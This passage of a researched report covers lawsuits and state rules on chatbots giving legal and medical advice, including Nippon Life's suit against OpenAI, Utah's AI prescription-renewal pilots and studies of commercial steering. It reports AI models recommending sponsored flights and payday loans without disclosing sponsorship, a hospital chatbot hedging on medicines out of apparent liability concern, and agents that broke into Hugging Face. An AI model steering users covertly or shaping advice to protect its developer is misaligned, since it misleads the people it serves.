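The part of the Illinois statute that Nippon Life quotes makes unlicensed practice a contempt of court, an offense against the court. The complaint cites no decision awarding damages to the opponent of the person who received the advice. Illinois judges in the 1840s saw the license requirement as protection for clients, and Dela Torre, the client in this case, is not complaining. She has described ChatGPT in court papers as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like [her]."

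However, a lawyer's license also protects courts and opponents, because lawyers must not file baseless motions and a judge can punish those who do. No such penalty applies to ChatGPT. The judge can still penalize Dela Torre, but she may be unable to pay a $300,000 bill.

An earlier case shows that a private plaintiff needs at least a concrete loss. In 2023 a federal judge in southern Illinois dismissed a suit by MillerKing, a small law firm, against the robot lawyer company DoNotPay. MillerKing had not shown that it lost any clients or income because of DoNotPay, whereas Nippon Life can show what it spent.

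If a court allowed the claim, the effects would reach beyond Illinois. *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (Berman, 2026) describes a decision by Colorado's regulators not to prioritize cases against developers of legal-help tools that meet certain conditions. That policy restrains only the regulators, so in a state that let opposing parties sue, a developer could satisfy the regulator and still face suits from insurers whose customers used its tool.

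The other two claims do not require proof that ChatGPT practiced law, but they have other difficulties. Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally caused Dela Torre to breach it. It argues that she told ChatGPT about the agreement and that OpenAI monitors conversations. But if no one at OpenAI read hers, a court would have to treat what the chatbot processed as something the company knew. Causation may also be hard to show because, according to the complaint, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer about reopening the case on January 3, 2025, four days before she turned to ChatGPT. The chatbot may have helped her do something she already wanted to do.

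In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT practices law. It argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT when doing so, and that the judge in her cases should deal with any bad arguments. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon Life points out that OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit tailored legal advice only in October 2025, after most of the filings.

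The two sides have also argued about whether software can intend anything. Kalish reports that Nippon Life cites OpenAI's account of how a swarm of AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life thinks contradicts its description of ChatGPT as a program that predicts the next words. The comparison is weak, because the behavior of agents that broke into a company's systems is little evidence about a chatbot that drafted motions at a user's request. OpenAI also argues that persistence is not the same as wanting a result.

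The judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss by October 9, 2026. A ruling might not answer the licensing question, since the judge could dismiss the case solely on the ground that Nippon Life is the wrong plaintiff.

### Patients who say they followed the advice

Three other suits against OpenAI come from people who say the advice hurt them or their child. All three are at an early stage in California, or rest on California law, and none has a known ruling.

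Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that led to a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. ChatGPT often mixed its advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI responded that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

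David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

The most serious case involves a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

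If the allegations are accurate, all three chatbots went well beyond general information. A tapering schedule for one patient is an individual treatment plan of the kind doctors draw up. Full transcripts could change this assessment, for instance by showing that ChatGPT repeatedly told Winters to see a doctor. Each plaintiff will also have to prove that the advice caused the harm. Rosenthal already had a doctor and chose to ignore him, so OpenAI can argue that he would have done so even without the chatbot's advice. Winters must show that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism.

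Proving that OpenAI needed a license may help these plaintiffs less than they hope. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not in itself prove negligence, and that she had to show he had treated her without proper skill. New York's legislature later changed that rule. California law is more favorable to patients because it presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a law and so causes the kind of injury that law was meant to prevent. OpenAI would then have to rebut the presumption. It could argue that a wrong answer caused the injury and that having a license would not have changed the answer.

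### The robot lawyer's advertising

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called the world's first robot lawyer. It promised that customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and quickly produce valid legal documents. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of making these claims without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and without hiring any lawyers to check.

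DoNotPay settled without admitting liability, and the commission made the order final in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may not advertise its service as a substitute for a professional unless it has evidence to support the claim. It may still offer legal help by computer, and the commission did not have to decide whether that help was the practice of law.

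Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case but wrote separately to clarify that limit. He doubted that the law should stop people from getting accurate legal advice from a computer. His statement does not bind courts or change the states' rules on unauthorized practice, but it shows that a regulator can punish false claims about a robot lawyer and still want such products to exist.

States are using similar laws against larger companies. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. According to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The article mentions no claim under licensing law. Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character Technologies under consumer protection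 law in January 2026, and added claims about children's data.

These states may have chosen consumer law because it can cover a chatbot's conversations with children as well as its medical advice. It also carries large penalties. In March 2026 New Mexico won $375 million from Meta because the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. The next day a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing platforms that harmed a user's mental health, and awarded $6 million.

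Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) treats the two verdicts as a guide to the Nippon Life case and calls the legal setup in all three "identical." That overstates the similarity, because a state sued in the first case and a harmed user sued in the second, and Nippon Life is neither. The verdicts are better models for the eight states and the three patient suits.

### Four ways to sue

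The cases rely on four main theories, which differ in what the plaintiff must prove and what a win would bring.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can usually sue | Usual remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The company practiced without a license or claimed to have one. Pennsylvania requires no injury. | State boards and prosecutors. Private suits are uncertain. | An order to stop, and in some states fines or criminal penalties | Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie |
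| Deception | The company made a misleading claim that matters to customers. | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Refunds, penalties and limits on advertising | DoNotPay |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused an injury. | The injured person or the family | Compensation | The California verdict against Meta and YouTube |
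| Product defect | The product had an unsafe design or poor warnings, which caused an injury. | The injured person or the family | Compensation | Stanford Law School's reading of the Nippon Life case |

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the broken leg to stop his blood thinner, and a clot puts him in the hospital. A medical board could ask for an order against the company, perhaps before he was hurt, but the order would not pay his bills. He might recover his subscription fee, and perhaps more, through a deception claim if the company had advertised answers as good as a doctor's, but he would probably have no such claim if it had promised nothing.

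Negligence and product defect are the claims that could get him compensation for his hospital stay. To win in negligence, he must persuade a court that the company owed him a duty of care, which the company will dispute. A product defect claim focuses on the design, so he may not need to prove that anyone was careless. He could argue that the company should have built the chatbot to ask about his other drugs first, or to refuse to recommend stopping a blood thinner. The company will reply that a chatbot's answer is a service or speech, not a product.

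If the chatbot's medical advice had been fine but it had told him to accept $18,000 for a claim worth $60,000, his legal position would be much weaker, because he would have lost only money. Courts generally limit product defect claims to physical injury and property damage. They usually allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss only when the two sides had a special relationship, such as lawyer and client. The company will deny that it had one with him. Even if he proved there was one, he would still have to prove what his claim was worth, in effect by trying the car crash case inside the chatbot case.

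The theories therefore protect patients better than people with legal problems. If the man were suing a human lawyer, he would have the same trouble proving what his claim was worth, but he would not have to argue that the lawyer owed him a duty. A company that sells legal advice without accepting a lawyer's duties may escape liability for the most likely harm, a bad settlement, which causes no physical injury.

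## Which states and countries permit or forbid professional services by AI?

Most of the lawsuits rely on licensing and consumer laws that predate chatbots. Since 2025, legislatures and regulators have also written rules specifically for AI. The strictest ban AI from medicine or therapy altogether. Others only forbid a chatbot to claim to be licensed. Colorado's legal regulators have chosen not to pursue developers who meet certain conditions, Utah lets AI renew prescriptions under supervision, and England has licensed law firms built around AI.

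### Bans on practice

Delaware probably has the broadest ban. According to the law firm Cooley, Delaware's 2026 law bars any "nonhuman entity," including an "agent powered by artificial intelligence," from holding a license to practice medicine or nursing, practicing medicine, or calling itself a doctor or a nurse. A company therefore could not argue in Delaware that the licensing rules cover only people, but it could still argue that its chatbot gives general information and does not practice medicine.

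The other bans concern therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine and Tennessee followed in 2026, according to *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

The count of seven bans is probably too high, because two other accounts describe Tennessee's law as a rule about what a chatbot may claim to be, which would leave six. Counts also vary with the method. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, included only laws that he could read in an official text. His list of six states with laws aimed at AI therapy includes Utah, which regulates such chatbots, but omits Colorado and Maine. Moen works for a company that sells an app, so his list is a weaker source than the statutes.

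Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and its 2025 act makes clear that a company may not offer therapy through AI instead. A licensed therapist may still use AI for two kinds of work:

- administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing
- supporting tasks, such as keeping session notes, tracking progress in anonymized data and finding outside services for a client

The therapist remains responsible for everything the software produces. The therapist also needs the client's written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or try to detect a client's emotions.

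Suppose the man with the broken leg is now afraid to drive. In Illinois he can read a self-help article about that fear, because the act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company may not sell him a chatbot therapist that leads him through weekly exercises. The law is less clear if he asks a general chatbot for the same exercises, because its maker never offered him therapy.

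California may draw a similar line. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that would let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. California was not on Ruder's list in November.

### Rules about what a chatbot may claim

A second group of laws restricts how AI systems present themselves, but not the advice they give. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) reports that California's Assembly Bill 489 bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN after a name, and from using designs that falsely suggest a licensed clinician is responding. Tennessee's Senate Bill 1580 covers only claims to be a licensed mental or behavioral health professional, and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Oregon's House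 Bill 2748 protects only nursing titles.

Emilie, the character in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, would probably violate the California and Tennessee rules by claiming to be a licensed psychiatrist, but Oregon's nursing rule would not apply to her.

These laws may also be hard to apply to advertising that suggests a license without claiming one. Athni points out that companies sell products as an "AI doctor" while the fine print denies that they practice medicine.

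State laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users, increasingly include rules against false claims. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies misrepresentation of licensed professional services as a common theme in twelve states' laws. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York has also advanced a bill against chatbots that imitate licensed professionals, according to MGM Law's *Curb Your AI* (2026).

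Texas is less strict. It requires disclosure when AI is used in diagnosis or treatment, and since 1999 it has exempted legal software that carries a clear notice.

### Colorado declines to prosecute

In September 2025 Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel adopted a "nonprosecution policy" for developers of legal-help tools. A subcommittee of a state supreme court advisory committee drafted it, according to Berman. Lawyers must supervise the developers, who must clearly disclose that they are not lawyers. The policy expires after three years.

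Jessica Yates, a lawyer quoted in Berman's account, said the policy is meant for people who represent themselves, such as tenants in disputes with landlords or insurers. Its supporters point to Courtroom5, a platform that has used AI to help tens of thousands of people argue their own cases. IAALS and Duke University's law school are preparing a toolkit for other states that want similar policies.

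Colorado's regulators might therefore not pursue a company that helped the injured man answer the insurer himself, if lawyers supervised the company's work. Private parties might still be able to sue it.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Most state medical and pharmacy laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, as Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such rules aside for an individual company only if the agency that enforces them agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

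In October 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The state announced the agreement on January 6, 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription." The licensing division promises to "forgo any enforcement action" for unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms.

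The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes apixaban, a common blood thinner. If the injured man lived in Utah and his apixaban was running out, the process would go as follows:

1. He opens a free account and proves his identity through an outside service.
2. He photographs his pill bottle. The system reads the label and checks that the name matches his.
3. The system searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a Utah clinician.
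4. It asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends his pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The man's case should therefore go to a doctor, because his gums are bleeding and the system has no authority to decide that he should stop taking the drug.

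Utah accepts that deciding to renew a prescription is still professional judgment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) that Doctronic is functionally "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure."

### When a doctor looks

Human review decreases as the program proceeds. Utah approved a similar schedule for Nolla Health, whose app writes initial prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

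| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients. A doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. | First 100 patients. Two doctors independently approve every prescription. |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients. A doctor reviews every renewal afterward. | Up to 500 patients. A doctor reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. | Doctors review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation and side effect. |

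Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires a review of all of them. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the difference could reflect a later change or a mistake.

Seven months after the January launch, the program was still in its first stage. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary of the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders,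 said the company can tune the system to approve more.

The 97% figure is a lenient measure, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepts it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. For Nolla, Utah requires 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events before the next stage. The Doctronic agreement sets no pass mark. If Utah applied Nolla's standard to Doctronic, the company would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted and pass if either doctor's approval were enough.

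The later stages depend on these rates. If the first doctor would question 90 of every 1,000 recommended renewals, a 5–10% sample would catch about five to nine of them, and the rest would reach patients unquestioned.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, records no serious safety incidents. According to the report, outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because doctors had already checked the prescription renewals in those months, the results could not show how safe the system is without a doctor's review.

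### The medical board objects

In an April 20, 2026, letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that doctors were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. The two sides later formed a joint working group.

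The board's description fits good practice better than ordinary practice. According to the state's May memorandum, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. In the memorandum, the state also concedes the board's main point, that missing records matter most in long-term illness. For example, a pharmacy record shows that a patient collected his tablets, but not that his kidneys are failing.

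The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records but not require it. It reasoned that a requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum proposes requiring current test results for apixaban, two other drugs that prevent clots, and a blood pressure pill, all of which were on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. Expert reviewers had approved the list before launch, so these corrections support the board's complaint that Utah should have consulted it earlier.

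The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to the final stage. It argues that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to use without a doctor's approval, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices that signed it. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The licensing division also promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. In the third stage, therefore, no license holder would have judged most renewals. The company would be accountable for them through lawsuits and the possible loss of its permission.

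Doctronic's terms of service could have weakened this arrangement. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a patient who paid $4 a renewal and ended up in the hospital could recover at most $200. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, evidently because a right to sue is worth little to a patient who has already waived it.

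The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Utah has also approved more programs. *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Legion Health's AI renews a limited set of psychiatric medicines. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) adds the company August AI and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

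### England licenses the firm

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, an AI-based firm that helps clients recover small unpaid debts. It needed approval because it conducts lawsuits. A chatbot in England that only told the injured man to refuse an offer would not need a license.

Garfield's software does much of a junior litigator's work. According to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, it prepared the witness statements, evidence disclosure and trial document bundles for a freelance HR consultant's £7,000 claim. The consultant won in June 2026. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) reports that the other side had a solicitor and a barrister, and that Australia has licensed no equivalent firm. The client paid less than $1,000, according to Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case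 in legal profession first*. One win is weak evidence of quality, since the consultant may have had the better case.

Robbie also reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. This is compatible with English rules, which hold named solicitors accountable for the firm without requiring them to check every document. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young is a solicitor, and he and any other solicitors responsible for the firm could lose their licenses if its systems fail. Utah, by contrast, excused the named prescriber from discipline and relied on its contract with the company.

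Other firms have followed. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lawfairy completed its first consumer case, a UK visa for a Swiss national, in November. *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation and describes itself as AI-powered but "human first," opened two weeks later.

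### Federal proposals

Congress has not settled whether AI may prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the product. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that federal and state law still did not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah had waived its own requirements, and the FDA had signaled that it would not intervene. Utah's programs therefore depend partly on the FDA's choice not to intervene, which a later administration could reverse.

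Another House bill, the CHATBOT Act, would forbid AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

A White House executive order of December 11, 2025, told federal agencies to work toward a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to review burdensome ones, and asked for draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws. Cooley explains that the order does not itself override any state law, so companies must still comply with the therapy bans and the rules on claims. Overriding them would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

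The FDA could also become more involved. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, regardless of its disclaimers. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that the agency is interested in reviewing generative AI devices through a process modeled on professional licensing. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft model guidelines for state boards.

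### Why therapy and legal help get different rules

Colorado is among the most permissive jurisdictions for AI legal help and among the most restrictive for AI therapy. A tenant there may use software to prepare a case against her landlord, and the regulator probably won't act against its developer. Judging by Ruder's list, however, no company may offer her a chatbot therapist.

Part of the explanation is that different bodies made the two policies. Colorado's legislature wrote the therapy law, while an office that enforces the state supreme court's rules issued the legal policy, so neither had to compare a chatbot therapist with a chatbot lawyer.

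The harms of AI therapy and AI legal services also differ. The Petrie-Flom Center cites research in which therapy chatbots mishandled psychiatric emergencies and encouraged delusions, and families have blamed chatbots for deaths. Legal mistakes usually cost money, and a judge or an opponent will read whatever the software drafts for court. But a tenant who misses a defense can be evicted, and nobody reviews a settlement that an injured man signs at home.

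Therapy is also harder to divide into safe and unsafe parts. A legal tool can explain a form without recommending a defense, but in therapy the conversation is the treatment. In a single exchange, a therapist may comfort someone, assess a symptom and try to change how the person thinks. A legislature that wants a clear rule may find it easier to ban the whole service.

Professional self-interest could also influence these rules, though the evidence is indirect. Colorado's policy is meant for people who represent themselves, few of whom would have hired a lawyer, so it takes little business from lawyers. Similarly, the 1932 agreement left California's auto clubs with the smallest claims. A chatbot therapist that charged a monthly fee might compete more directly with human therapists.

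The case for access applies to therapy as much as to law, because many anxious people have no therapist, just as many tenants have no lawyer. Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots but is not among Ruder's seven states, has been more willing to act on this argument. It has signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, that gives the company some regulatory flexibility.

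## Do the harms behind the old bans recur when a model gives the advice?

Illinois bars companies from selling AI therapy, while Utah lets software renew prescriptions under supervision. Which state is wiser depends partly on whether the harms behind the old bans recur when a model gives the advice. Judges and medical associations named five: divided loyalty, lay control, excessive caseloads, commercial exploitation, and the lack of anyone to hold accountable. They were thinking of a doctor or lawyer on a company's payroll, but no doctor or lawyer is involved when a company's chatbot tells the man with the broken leg to refuse the $18,000.

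### Whose interests does the advice serve?

The New York court feared in 1910 that a salaried lawyer would follow the company's directions at the client's expense. A company can also direct the advice a model gives, so the same harm could recur.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged the models, but did not require them, to favor airlines that paid the site a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the models brought up a sponsored flight the user had not asked for, they often did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it 98% of the time.

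Steering also works on people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

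| How the site promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

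The labels made no statistically significant difference to what readers chose, which is a reason to doubt rules that rely on disclosure alone. However, choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, and people might resist more when their health or a settlement is at risk. They might also resist less, because most readers know their own taste in novels better than they know injury law.

A company could steer customers even if nothing in the answer is false or biased. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks mainly about features on which the sponsored product does well. Even when the user answers truthfully and the assistant follows the answers, the user may end up with the worse product. An accident-claims app that profited from quick settlements could likewise ask the injured man about his hospital bills so far but never ask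 whether he needs another operation, which would make the $18,000 look generous.

Users can easily defend themselves against some of this by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. With that request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on OpenAI's. But a user has to suspect a problem before asking, and only 22% of the readers whom Salvi's chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

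### Advice that protects the company

A company's interests can shape advice even without an advertiser. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. They randomly chose half of the patients who booked online with one of 117 doctors and gave them a link to a medical chatbot before the appointment. They analyzed 11,666 visits.

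The chatbot added cautions to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of mentions. Doctors' decisions then shifted in the same direction. Patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%. Only 17% of them had used the chatbot, so the researchers estimate that its effect on those who did was about five times larger.

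Chen and colleagues think developers' fear of lawsuits explains the pattern. A developer could be sued if its model recommends a drug that hurts someone, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its models' behavior. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate it from concern for patients, since warnings about self-medication also keep people safe.

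A model that recommends extra tests to protect its company from liability resembles the company doctor whose opinion saved the mine owner money. It also resembles the human doctor who orders an extra scan for fear of a malpractice suit. If liability pushes both the model and the human doctor toward testing, a ban on corporate practice would not remove that pressure.

### Ads beside the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan in the United States. By October, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

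OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* promises that ads do not influence answers. The ads run on separate systems and appear below the answer with a label. If OpenAI keeps that promise, ChatGPT, unlike Wu's flight assistants, has no sponsors written into its instructions. The experiments therefore show what a company could do with a model and how few users would notice.

In April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, a change it confirmed to Marketing Brew for *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. The version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) dated November 20 still bars ads in conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship, but now lets licensed US lawyers advertise, including for personal injury work. As recently as August, the page barred ads for legal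 advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

Under these rules, the man's question about his bleeding gums should carry no ad. His question about the insurer's offer might carry one from an injury firm, possibly an investor-owned one from Arizona, unless OpenAI's systems treated his injury or his bills as a sensitive matter. The firm would want him to refuse the offer and hire a lawyer. That could be good advice, and the firm might make the same pitch on a billboard outside the hospital, but the billboard's owner would not also be answering his legal questions.

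Search Engine Journal also reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking tools, found ads on 28.69% of commercial health prompts in July. These were shopping questions, so the count does not show that OpenAI broke its rule on personal health conversations. OpenAI could be punished under consumer law for a false promise about ads, but no licensing rule stops it from changing its policy.

### Who writes the instructions?

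Lay control, in which unlicensed people make professional decisions, can affect a model's advice at two points. The developer's staff set training goals, such as how readily the model should name a diagnosis or send someone to a doctor. The deployer's staff then write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions for every conversation and which users normally cannot see.

Under OpenAI's 2025 guidelines, as Chen and colleagues describe them, its models were to give medical information but not definitive advice, and to refer users to licensed professionals. A deployer can add to these goals or work against them. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, warns that even a well-trained model can act against users if its prompt puts engagement ahead of accuracy or omits safeguards.

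If the owner of an accident-claims app added "Encourage users to accept any offer that covers their medical bills" to the model's instructions, that sentence would shape the advice to every customer, including the man whose claim is worth $60,000. An investor who wanted the same result from Dr. Lee's clinic would have to persuade her, pay her or replace her. Some models might not follow the instruction, as the wide spread in Wu's results suggests, but the developer decides how to train for that and the deployer decides which model to use. Colorado's policy on legal-help tools provides for a supervising lawyer, but licensing law generally gives no doctor or lawyer the final say over the developer's or the deployer's instructions.

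Lay control of this kind is more complete than anything the old courts described, but it is also easier to prove, because a regulator could read a system prompt, while a manager can pressure a doctor in conversation and leave no trace. Companies have some good reasons to keep prompts private, such as protecting the system from users who try to manipulate it. *AISPA* points out that there is no shared standard for judging whether a prompt serves users, so a regulator who obtained one would have little to measure it against.

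### Loans for people in trouble

Sellers of secret cures were the clearest cases of commercial exploitation in the old record. Their nearest counterparts in the experiments are payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans. Wu and colleagues told models that such lenders were sponsors, then had a user ask for help with money. GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time.

Maier's team found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include any reply that named a lender to warn against it. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and concluded that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. The instructions told the models to "promote" the lenders, which is a stronger push than the one in the flight test, and the two OpenAI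 models were old by 2026. The finding is still serious because a clinic owner with a useless remedy once had to find a doctor willing to prescribe it, while a company may need only a one-sentence instruction to make software recommend a bad product.

OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT ban ads for detox programs and supplements with unsupported health claims, products much like the old liquor cures. The rules do not bind a company that builds its own app on an open-weight model.

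### From tired doctors to one repeated mistake

The old complaint about caseloads, that low pay forced doctors to rush, mostly doesn't apply when a model gives the advice. The Sichuan hospital's outpatient visits averaged about nine minutes, while a patient can ask a chatbot twenty follow-up questions at midnight without delaying anyone else.

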